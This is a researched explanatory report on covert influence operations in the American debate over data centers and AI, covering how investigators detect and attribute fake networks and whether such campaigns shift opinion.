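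The clearest Russian deception targeted the Firebird data center in Hrazdan, Armenia, which uses chips from the American company Nvidia. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation known for inventing news stories, published a story about a "magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days" on a website imitating TechCrunch. On an imitation of the technology site Gizmodo, it claimed under a real journalist's name that the power supply could not support the facility.

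Scientists cannot predict an earthquake's size and date in this way, but the subject was well chosen for Armenia, where an earthquake killed about 25,000 people in 1988. Alethea did not say how many people had seen the two stories. The motive probably had more to do with Armenia than with AI. Armenia, long a close ally of Russia, has been moving toward the West, so a prominent project with American technology was an obvious target. The stories are evidence that Russian operators will lie about a data center when it serves their purposes, but they were not part of the American backlash.

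### Influence for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. They originated in Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere. Anthropic did not describe any of them as targeting the debate over AI or data centers, but they show how easily a client could buy a campaign that does.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some for American readers, under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles in comments. The agency supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying, and rewrote some news stories with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned its articles about the conflict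 between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Someone running a smaller operation in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 posts that were meant to sound like ordinary Kenyans and praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price increase. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, and one new prompt would adapt it to praise a data center or its opponents.

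Anthropic and OpenAI can see an influence operation being prepared only if its operators use their models. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* reports that state-backed operators in both countries used freely downloadable Chinese models to create and run fake accounts with little human help. One Iranian campaign posed as residents of major American cities and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. These claims come from unnamed American officials and security researchers, and the campaigns were reportedly about politics and current events. A similar campaign against data centers, run on the same kind of models, would not appear in the records of ChatGPT or Claude.

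### The mowed fields of Facebook

The most popular fake posts about data centers may have come from people with no position on the issue. 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin" that posted AI-made pictures for people proud of their state. In a common one, a farmer had supposedly mowed a message into a field refusing to give up an inch of land to a data center. The Michigan version had a lake and a water tower labeled "Michigan," and the Kentucky version mentioned bourbon and horses.

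Some posts distorted real events. Delsia Bare and her mother turned down $26 million for their Kentucky farmland. A Facebook page for University of Alabama football fans moved the story to Alabama, added an AI-made image that apparently drew on local news coverage of Bare, and praised "Alabama pride." That post got 56 likes and five shares, but many others had thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. Most of the Chinese posts that OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. Facebook likes can be fake, however, and nobody has published an audit of the likes on these posts.

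The motive appears to be money from advertisements and links. McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at Alethea, called data centers probably the ideal subject for anyone seeking engagement, because they are a local issue in all 50 states and touch existing grievances (quoted in HotNews.ro's *China și Rusia au pornit în SUA o campanie de ură anti-AI*, a Romanian account of a New York Times story). Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a nonprofit that works with local officials, told 404 Media that the spammers' interest showed how uncontroversial opposition had become. He works with opponents of data centers, but his point is reasonable because content farms make money by following popular taste. But they also profit from arguments, and some commenters were furious that the pages had used AI to attack AI.

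The operators' identities are uncertain. 404 Media's reporter messaged several pages and wrote to an email address that many of the pages shared, but got no reply. Alethea traced a network of similarly named pages to Bangladesh. That network had dozens of Facebook and Instagram pages and groups, while 404 Media counted hundreds, so other people may be running some of those. Alethea also found near-identical TikTok videos in which a computer voice read "breaking news" about data centers.

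A commercial operator can still end up serving a government. Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *#PuppetMaster*, traced some of Spamouflage's fake Facebook accounts to a seller in Bangladesh that mainly used the name Salva Store. No evidence connects the seller to the pages themed around US states. But a page with a large Texan audience is valuable to anyone who wants to reach Texans, and its followers would have no reason to notice a change of owner.

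Readers can easily miss these differences. HotNews.ro opens its article by attributing the fake pictures of American opposition to a campaign by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, and only later connects them to the network in Bangladesh.

### Who published the findings

Most of the organizations behind these findings have a commercial interest in the subject.

| Activity | Likely operator | Published volume | Publisher | Publisher's interest |
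| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Private Chinese contractor | Not given | OpenAI | Needs more data centers |
| Tech and Tariffs | Chinese, institution unknown | Not given | OpenAI | Target of the data theft claims |
| Bot farm on X | Suspected Chinese | 200 of about 200,000 accounts | X | Its owner, Elon Musk, builds AI data centers |
| State media coverage | China, Russia and Iran | About 700 mentions in six months | Alethea | Sells monitoring of such campaigns |
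| Fake stories about Firebird | Storm-1516, Russia | Two stories described | Alethea | Sells monitoring of such campaigns |
| State-themed Facebook pages | Spammers, some in Bangladesh | Hundreds of pages | 404 Media | A news outlet that often covers AI spam |

OpenAI would benefit if Americans saw their neighbors' objections as Chinese propaganda. But it acknowledged that concerns about energy prices already existed and that the campaign had not spread beyond the accounts running it. These admissions are more believable because they go against OpenAI's interests.

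Alethea also accepted that the opposition was real, but its conclusions were more alarming than its evidence. It warned of "material disruption" to infrastructure projects and advised organizations with controversial projects to assume they were already targets. Many of those organizations are potential customers. Other researchers can confirm that the fake TechCrunch page existed, but the forecast rests on Alethea's judgment.

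### Operations in favor of AI

None of these publishers described a network of fake accounts promoting American data centers or AI companies. That is only weak evidence that no such network exists, because X was investigating suspected Chinese accounts and Alethea was studying foreign amplification of the opposition. Neither was likely to find fake supporters created by an American developer.

The only pro-AI messaging in these findings promoted Chinese AI. Alethea counted about 46 Chinese state media articles that portrayed China's computing infrastructure as a success and America's as a failure, and domestic news sites repeated the theme for Chinese readers. The Chinese government evidently does not object to AI or data centers as such, unlike many of the Americans its operators were imitating.

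The known campaigns in the United States have used real people, such as the influencers Build American AI paid. A developer could instead hire an agency like the one in France to create fake personas posing as neighbors.

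## How do investigators tell a coordinated fake network from real people?

Investigators look at how an account behaves, which other accounts behave the same way and, if they have access, who logs in to it. They can rarely tell who wrote a post from its text alone, because a post by a real Maryland resident and one by an invented "Thomas Jackson" can be identical.

### Actors, behavior and content

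*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides online deception into three parts. Manipulative actors knowingly hide who they are and what they want. Deceptive behavior covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts or paid likes. Harmful content is the material they spread, such as a false cure or a doctored photograph.

Investigators can take very different amounts of time to establish that a story is false, that the accounts spreading it are coordinated, and who runs them. On September 11, 2014, Twitter accounts began warning of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon realized that there had been no accident. Investigators later showed that the accounts had worked together to imitate a local panic. It took a few more years for technology companies and the US government to confirm that the Internet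 Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St. Petersburg, Russia, was responsible.

An account's behavior is better evidence than its posts, because it is hard to find an innocent reason for one team to run dozens of accounts under made-up names. The accounts that posted about PJM's power auctions shared genuine articles, and plenty of real Americans agreed with them, so neither their content nor their opinions would have exposed them.

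Judging behavior is also fairer, because the same rule applies to both sides of an argument. François thought governments focused on content because anyone can see it, and warned that this risked restricting lawful speech. The Transatlantic Working Group's *A 'Disinformation ABC' & other strategies to address malevolent speech online* (2019) advised policymakers to focus on actors and behavior for the same reason.

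### What platforms and outsiders can see

Platforms have the best evidence, but every kind of evidence has possible innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logins and internet addresses | The platform | The operators' location, or one person behind several accounts | A shared office, or a virtual private network |
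| Device details | The platform | Many accounts on one phone | A volunteer who runs several groups' pages |
| Payments | The platform | Who bought the advertisements | An agency paying for an ordinary client |
| Posting times | Anyone | Office hours in another country, or simultaneous posts | Breaking news |
| Shared links, text and images | Anyone | A common source | A popular article or a campaign's toolkit |

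DiResta writes that Twitter's private signals might make it confident that a network was operating from China without showing who ran it or whether the government had directed it. Outsiders had the advantage of seeing several platforms at once, and their findings supported Twitter's conclusions in some cases but not others.

Since November 2025, X has let anyone see the country where the company believes an account is based. The label can be wrong if the user travels or uses a virtual private network, and a competent foreign operator would use one.

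### Looking for improbable similarity

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, assume that real users act somewhat independently of one another. A surprising lack of independence is therefore evidence of coordination. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose something that coordinated accounts would probably share, such as images, links or posting times, and leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
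2. Record which accounts shared which items. Very popular items can count for less, since many strangers mention the same celebrity.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is. One measure divides the number of items both accounts shared by the number that either shared. If two accounts each posted 10 images and 8 were the same, the score is 8 out of 12, or 0.67. With one image in common, it is 1 out of 19, or 0.05.
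4. Keep only the strongest links, such as the top 1 percent, pull out the groups of accounts they connect, and have a person examine each group.

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) explains that the accounts do not need to follow or reply to one another. Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on posts about the Hong Kong protests and found 315 suspicious accounts in three groups. One group posted images supporting the protests, and the other two posted images opposing them.

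The last step is weak because some pairs of accounts are always the most similar, even if everyone is acting alone. Researchers also have to choose a similarity cutoff. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), for example, used 0.7 for matching text, a figure borrowed from earlier research.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) test whether accounts behave more similarly than chance would produce. They shuffle the times at which accounts acted, while keeping patterns that have ordinary causes, such as daily routines or a rush to share a popular story. Only similarity beyond what the shuffled data show counts as evidence of coordination. Comparison with ordinary behaviour can reverse a finding. Pantè and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of the coordination between states that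 earlier studies had suggested.

Some networks are also too small or too subtle to find. A formula derived by Iannucci and colleagues implies that, among 10,000 accounts, a group of 10 must coordinate about four times as strongly as a group of 100 to be detected by a search of every possible group. Such a search is rarely practical, so in practice the coordination must be even stronger. Combining four independent and equally strong kinds of evidence, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, halves the strength needed in each.

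### When most flagged accounts are real

When fakes are rare, even an accurate test can flag more real accounts than fake ones. For example, if 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, a test that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real accounts would flag 95 fake accounts and 495 real ones.

- Of the 100 fake accounts, the test flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 real accounts, it flags 495.
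- In total it flags 590 accounts, and 95 of them, or about 16 percent, are fake.

The share of flagged accounts that are fake depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among all the accounts tested. If 20 percent of the accounts were fake, about 83 percent of those flagged would be. Investigators therefore do better to start from a lead, such as a suspicious image or a tip from another company, than to test everyone who complains about electricity bills.

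A second test also helps if it makes different mistakes. An equally accurate and fully independent test of the 590 flagged accounts would still flag about 90 fake accounts and 25 real ones. But tests for matching text and matching posting times are not independent, since both would flag volunteers who paste the same message on the same evening.

The same arithmetic applies to published accuracy figures. Two Six Technologies reports that its models for finding pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X find 83 percent of the fakes in testing, with an average precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) of 86 percent. Precision falls when fakes are rarer than they were in the test. If half the test accounts were fake, the same models would be right about only one in 17 flagged accounts in a population with 1 percent fakes. The company also uses human judgment, which should improve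 on that.

The firm looks for accounts that at least sometimes post explicitly in favor of China or Russia. It excludes accounts that discuss only another country's politics, so it would not count a "Thomas Jackson" who wrote only about Maryland's electricity prices.

### Real people who look coordinated

On October 22, 2018, shortly before the American midterm elections, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found consisted of 404 accounts posting the same sequences of hashtags. They were using an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but that didn't make their owners fake or insincere.

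An advocacy group that gives its members a paragraph to post before a data center hearing would produce the same pattern. Pacheco and colleagues mention that "share" buttons on news sites also cause false alarms because they fill in identical text. The method's developers acknowledge that it cannot determine intent or authenticity. Software that rates how automated an account seems doesn't solve the problem, because most of the coordinated accounts looked human in two of the three cases where the developers could check.

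Researchers often define coordination as suspicious or exceptional similarity between accounts, whether or not the accounts are authentic. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) uses this definition. To call the accounts fake, investigators need further evidence, such as a stolen profile picture or one operator logged in to 40 accounts.

### When AI rewrites every post

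Matching text was once the easiest sign of a fake network. In 2020 Pacheco and colleagues compared hashtags, partly because they already expected operators to have AI models reword their posts.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much rewording matters. They took real posts from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging app, and added AI-written fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels. This meant they knew exactly which channels were fake. Researchers almost never know this on a real platform.

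A detector that looked for identical text found every copied campaign, but did no better than chance when each channel posted its own version of the message. One that looked for simultaneous posts worked until the channels spread their posts over six hours. A detector that compared meaning found every campaign in which each channel posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

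The detector failed against quiet campaigns. When each fake channel pushed a vague claim once a day, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80 percent of a campaign whose channels each used a distinct voice, the detector also had to flag 16.6 percent of the real channels. With 10 fake channels among roughly 200, that means about 32 false alarms for 8 correct ones.

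The detector's errors were also uneven. It wrongly flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were tiny, though, and in a different test a detector based on shared wording wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same sources were the most likely to be mistaken for a campaign. Local groups that all share the same few articles about a proposed data center could be mistaken for one too.

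Real operators have so far been less careful than these simulated ones. In November 2025 Graphika reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of imitation news sites, had sometimes left its AI instructions in published articles by mistake. Other operators may be getting more careful. Two Six Technologies found that fake accounts on X now post more slowly than in 2024, and that more of the pro-Russian ones go silent for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would.

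Ordinary users also write with AI now, which may make them harder to tell from fake accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation in which AI generated the ordinary channels too, and those channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. None of the detectors worked in that simulation, but it was an extreme case because a single model wrote everything.

### From a country to a commander

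After finding a fake network, investigators can try to attribute it to a country, then to an operator, then to whoever gave the orders. Each step needs evidence that is harder to obtain.

Login records, payment currencies, working hours and language can point to the country a network is run from. Each is weak evidence alone, since a virtual private network can hide a location and an operator can imitate another country's habits. Even correctly identifying the country doesn't show who runs the network, which could be anyone from a government ministry to a student selling followers.

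To name the company or office behind a network, investigators need evidence that ties particular people to the accounts, such as a work report, a registered website, a payment or a careless post. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes 686 accounts on X that used AI to support Republican candidates. Some of their posts revealed the AI use. One account told a senator it was an AI model trained by OpenAI, and others posted fragments of instructions that promised the model a $2,000 tip for obeying and threatened to kill kittens if it refused.

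Linvill and Warren identified the software and who wrote those instructions, which he had published on his blog for anyone to use. They could not identify the network's operator. The network seemed too elaborate for one enthusiast, but its targets, which included both candidates and issues, did not suggest a foreign government. The researchers thought a domestic campaign was possible, if not likely.

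Proving that a government ordered an operation generally takes contracts, internal messages, witnesses or intelligence. This evidence tends to come from leaks and criminal investigations. In 2024 the Justice Department published an affidavit about Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of The Washington Post and Fox News. The affidavit used notes from inside one of the contractors to describe meetings with Kremlin officials. Without such records, an investigator can say that an operation served a government's interests, but not that the government ordered it, because a patriotic volunteer or a contractor hoping for more work could have acted alone.

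By this standard, OpenAI identified a probable type of operator for the data center accounts it investigated, while X identified only a suspected country.

### The Breakout Scale

Detecting an operation and identifying who runs it do not show how far its message traveled. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed six categories for comparing operations while they are still running. Nimmo was then at Graphika and later led the OpenAI investigation that used his scale.

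| Category | What has happened | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Fake accounts in Poland sent 15,000 tweets against protesters in 2017, and the topic died within hours |
| Two | The content reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | The early Spamouflage network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
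| Three | The content spreads among real users on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | The *Los Angeles Times* included two tweets from Russian fake accounts in a 2017 article |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim, spread by the Kremlin, about a Syrian rescue group |
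| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russian hackers leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016, and the party's chair resigned |

An operation can move up or down the scale. It usually stays in Category Three only briefly, because a story that spreads among real people on several platforms tends to attract reporters.

Nimmo designed the scale to measure potential impact because outsiders rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve and cannot easily separate its effects from those of everything else people see. An operation can therefore be placed in Category Six even if it fails. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies outside an Islamic center in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns to one of them. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally, about 60 came to oppose it, and nobody was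 hurt. Nimmo still put the incident in Category Six because two armed groups might have met.

He also counts hostile coverage as breakout, because it can bring the content to new readers. A newspaper that reprints a fake account's cartoon to expose the account could therefore move an ignored operation up to Category Four, even though the newspaper's readers would know the account was fake.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral and is a poor fit for operations that do not need a large audience. The accounts Linvill and Warren found only replied to other people's posts, so a typical reply got a few dozen views and almost no shares. A reply that insults a dissident can still serve its purpose if only the dissident reads it.

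### Less outside scrutiny

From 2018, Twitter published data on many of the foreign networks it removed. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024, including some of covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the day after the company released data to researchers. In 2023 the company ended free access to its data for academics and quoted some of them prices of $42,000 a month or more. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which Facebook posts were spreading, and replaced it with one that most journalists could not use.

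The Stanford group lost most of its staff in June 2024. DiResta, whose contract Stanford did not renew, blames political pressure, though the group's founding grants were also running out. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work on child safety would continue. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed that December after Congress declined to renew its authority. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced it.

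Supporters of the closings argued that these institutions had helped the government censor Americans. Their main evidence was the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford group helped run in 2020. It reported election posts to platforms, many of them by Americans. By the partnership's own count, platforms labeled, removed or restricted about a third of the links it reported. House Republicans led by Jim Jordan said officials had used the researchers to do what the First Amendment forbids the government to do itself.

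Critics also objected to the Global Engagement Center's funding of the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that advised advertisers and rated several conservative American news sites as high-risk. The State Department said its grant had paid for work abroad. Two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued in 2023.

DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that the center sent it only 15 tips relevant to the election, that 13 concerned foreign state media, and that none asked for censorship. Her reply answers the charge about the center better than the wider complaint, because most of the posts the partnership reported had not come from the center. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a related lawsuit without settling the matter, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government's contacts with platforms had caused their injuries.

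The complaint is strongest against researchers who send platforms lists of Americans' posts. It is much weaker against a platform that removes a network and then publishes what the network did, because publishing the findings restricts nobody's speech. The political fight damaged both kinds of work.

Some of this work is resuming, mostly without platform data. X announced its own takedown in August 2026, and soon afterward a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyze foreign propaganda and map bot networks. In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a right to platform data, and regulators fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, partly for obstructing that access. But the law covers risks within the European Union, so researchers would struggle to use it to study accounts posing as Maryland residents.

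## Did covert amplification change what people think?

Covert posts about data centers probably did not change American opinion enough for a poll to detect, though nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would require knowing who saw the fake posts and what those people thought before and after. Researchers have instead counted reactions to the posts, which is weak evidence, and have run stronger studies of an earlier and far larger Russian campaign.

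### Counting likes

Darren Linvill of Clemson University traced some of the accounts that X announced in August 2026 by searching a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He searched for #capacityauction, a hashtag that appeared in both X's screenshots and OpenAI's June report. He found 90 posts, all from January 2026, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, which relays his findings from Business Insider. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

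His data don't quite support that conclusion. Most people who read a post don't like, share or answer it, so a post with no engagement may still have had readers. The search would also have missed accounts that never used the hashtag, possibly as many as 141 of the 200. X can count views but has not published them, and TNW had not seen Linvill's spreadsheet. Still, posts from new accounts with hardly any followers are unlikely to reach many people.

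High like counts can also mislead. DiResta points out that some accounts in a fake network write posts while others like and share them to make them look popular. A count of zero is more informative than a high one, because nobody would fake zero likes to make a post look popular.

The timing is also evidence against a large effect. The posts Linvill found were from January, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center recorded the 12-point rise in local opposition between its February–March survey and its summer one. Posts that had already stopped are unlikely to have caused a rise over the following months. But Change Research found that opinion had begun to turn earlier, between March 2025 and April 2026, a period that overlaps with the campaign.

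Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that neither of the Chinese campaigns his team exposed seemed to have gained much authentic engagement, Radio Big Boy (2026) reported. The article also reported that Graphika linked 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms to Spamouflage, and that they posted AI-made messages and images about AI, data centers and competition with China. If Graphika is right, the contractor that OpenAI found was not the only covert operator posting about AI. But the number of accounts and platforms reflects the operators' effort and is weak evidence of how many people read the posts.

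### The 2022 midterms

Covert networks often get little attention. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the six networks whose posts Twitter shared before that year's elections, three with technical links to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes. Three accounts posing as Floridians who wanted gun control never got more than 78 likes on a tweet.

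A few accounts did much better. One network of 16 accounts, whose technical traces pointed to both Iran and Israel, collected almost 1.36 million likes on 24,579 tweets, an average of 55 each. Its most successful fake persona, "Alicia Smith," had 24,319 followers, and several dozen of her tweets passed 5,000 engagements. In one popular tweet, she joked that Donald Trump's America was Stephen King's best horror story. The network also used hashtags such as #FBR ("follow-back resistance"), which real Trump opponents used to find and follow one another.

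The people who liked that joke probably disliked Trump already. Likes can show that a fake account found an audience, but not that it changed anyone's mind. DiResta and colleagues also credited Twitter with removing the networks before they gained significant reach, so the networks may have failed partly because they were removed. The same could be true of X's accounts, which had only a few days to find readers.

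### What the Russian campaign did to its readers

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, had years to find readers. Two research teams have compared the views of Americans who came across its posts with those of Americans who didn't.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, with a follow-up after the election. Participants let the researchers see whom they followed, so the researchers could collect the posts that could have appeared in their feeds over eight months. Of these 1.2 billion posts, 786,634, or about one in 1,500, came from foreign influence campaigns, mostly Russian.

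One percent of participants accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

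The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship for eight issues, such as the border wall, or for ideology, perceived polarization or voting. Their estimate for Trump's vote share was a loss of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. For the issue and polarization questions, they could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) in all but one of 18 tests, but they could have missed smaller ones.

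The study has other gaps. It measured what was in people's feeds but not what they read, and it could not assign exposure at random. It covered only posts on Twitter, so the results don't cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats.

In October and November 2017, Bail, Guay and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week (*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, 2019). They used confidential data from Twitter to identify respondents who had interacted with Russian accounts, which included liking or sharing a troll's post, following a troll, or having a friend who mentioned one. They found no significant change in any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, opinions on issues and the political accounts people followed.

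That test had much less power to detect an effect than its sample size would lead readers to expect. Only 44 people interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the two surveys, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 who never had. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of groups that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Field experiments on targeted issue advertising find effects close to 0.01, according to Eady and colleagues. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer test, from 2016 to 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with a troll. It found no effect either, but its only outcome was where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative.

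The study left out independents, and it came too late to measure the effect of the 2016 campaign. It also could not establish whether the trolls had made some issues seem more important or influenced candidates and journalists. Those gaps matter for data centers, because a campaign might succeed by getting people to care about a subject they had ignored.

By contrast, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) suggests that the trolling was helping Trump. The troll farm's English-language tweets fell by 35 percent on Russian public holidays, when its staff presumably had the day off. On 15 such holidays before the 2016 election, the Democrats' chances in an online betting market rose by about one percentage point and the Republicans' fell by about as much. American holidays had no such effect.

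The test is clever, but betting prices reflect what gamblers expect, and they can move without any voter changing sides. It is also unclear why Americans would favor the Democrats more for one day because a troll farm was closed for a holiday. The sample is only fifteen holidays. The same method found no effect on betting about the 2020 election, though that test covered only eight. Almond and colleagues declined to calculate the effect of each troll tweet, because other Russian operations may have paused on the same days.

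The Russian results may not apply fully to data centers, because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016. Data centers were still unfamiliar to many people in early 2026, and people with no settled view should be easier to influence. But the Russian operation ran for years with thousands of accounts, while the accounts Linvill traced each lasted a few posts.

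### The arithmetic of scale

The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so Annenberg's 12-point rise represents about 32 million people. Annenberg surveyed only citizens, and excluding noncitizens would lower the figure by a few million.

Suppose a hostile post were so successful that it permanently turned one in every 100 readers against data centers. The fake accounts would then have needed 3.2 billion readers, 12 times the adult population, to produce the whole rise in opposition, and 32 million to produce even a hundredth of it. Linvill found 90 posts, and if all 200 fake accounts on X had posted three times each, there would have been 600.

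Eady and colleagues estimated that about 32 million Americans may have had Russian posts in their Twitter feeds in 2016, but they found no evidence that the campaign changed the opinions of the people they studied.

The calculation covers only posts that persuade their own readers. A small operation could have a larger effect if it persuaded people in long conversations, or if it reached a local council member or someone with a large audience.

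### The best case for an effect

AI systems have become very good at persuasion in controlled experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 online survey participants in Britain. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

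| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

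At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If an AI had held one such conversation with every adult in the United States, and each point of agreement became a point of opposition to data centers, the lasting increase in opposition would be about a sixth of the rise that Annenberg recorded.

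Nobody has shown this kind of persuasion at work in the AI debate. The experiments were not about data centers, and the participants were paid to have long conversations, whereas the Chinese accounts posted cartoons, short comments and links. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert operations reportedly use AI to chat with the public, so a future campaign could try it. It would still have to get strangers to keep talking. The researchers also point out that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

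A second possibility is that a real person with a large following picks up a fake account's content. Before the 2016 election, Eric Trump, Donald Trump Jr. and the campaign aide Kellyanne Conway all posted material from @TEN_GOP, a likely Russian account, according to the Washington Post, cited by Almond and colleagues. In 2022 one of the networks linked to Iran ran a fake progressive group called 10Votes, which had only 2,244 Twitter followers. DiResta and colleagues found that a candidate for county commissioner in Texas had shared its endorsement on his Facebook page, and that an NBC station in Washington had quoted one of its tweets.

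In the AI debate, investigators have not reported any politician or influencer repeating the Chinese accounts' posts before OpenAI exposed the accounts. Such a case would be hard to trace because the accounts linked to genuine news stories. An influencer who shared the same story may have found it in the newspaper.

State-run websites could also reach people through chatbots, which search the web and are trained on it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Russian-linked Portal Kombat sites and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test on four chatbots later that year and found only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, mostly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The two tests used different questions, which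 probably explains much of the gap. Neither covered American data centers, but chatbots can now draw on thousands of reliable articles about those. Chatbots might be easier to mislead about something obscure, such as the invented earthquake forecast for the Firebird site in Armenia.

A small operation could most plausibly matter at a local hearing, where a few voices can affect a decision. Prophecy Gov's database of public meetings contains an average of about 11 comments per meeting on data centers, and an operator could add three or four without changing national opinion. But over 90 percent of the comments in that database were already negative, so a council would rarely learn anything new from one more complaint.

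A fake resident also can't easily attend events in person. In 2022 one of the fake Floridians asked two groups in Tallahassee how to join their abortion rights rally. When they answered, the account apologized and said it had to leave on a business trip the next day. Written comments are easier to fake. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to federal regulators about internet rules in 2017 were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them. A fake account could also recruit real people to attend events, as the Internet Research Agency did for its rallies in Houston.

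No investigator has publicly documented a foreign operation doing any of this in a data center fight. The Chinese contractor's planned Facebook personas could have joined local groups, but OpenAI did not report finding the personas. Officials deny that foreign posts influenced them, though they would probably deny it even if it were true. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who froze data center construction in August, said on Fox News that China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted after listening to constituents, TNW reports. He also had a more obvious reason for the freeze, because the state had requests for five times as much power as it could supply.

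### When exposure supplies the audience

X's announcement of the Chinese accounts, which included screenshots of their posts, had 3.2 million views when TNW wrote about it. News outlets also described or reprinted the posts. Far more Americans therefore learned of the cartoons from X, which had removed them, than could have seen them on the original accounts. Such press coverage counts as breakout on Nimmo's scale.

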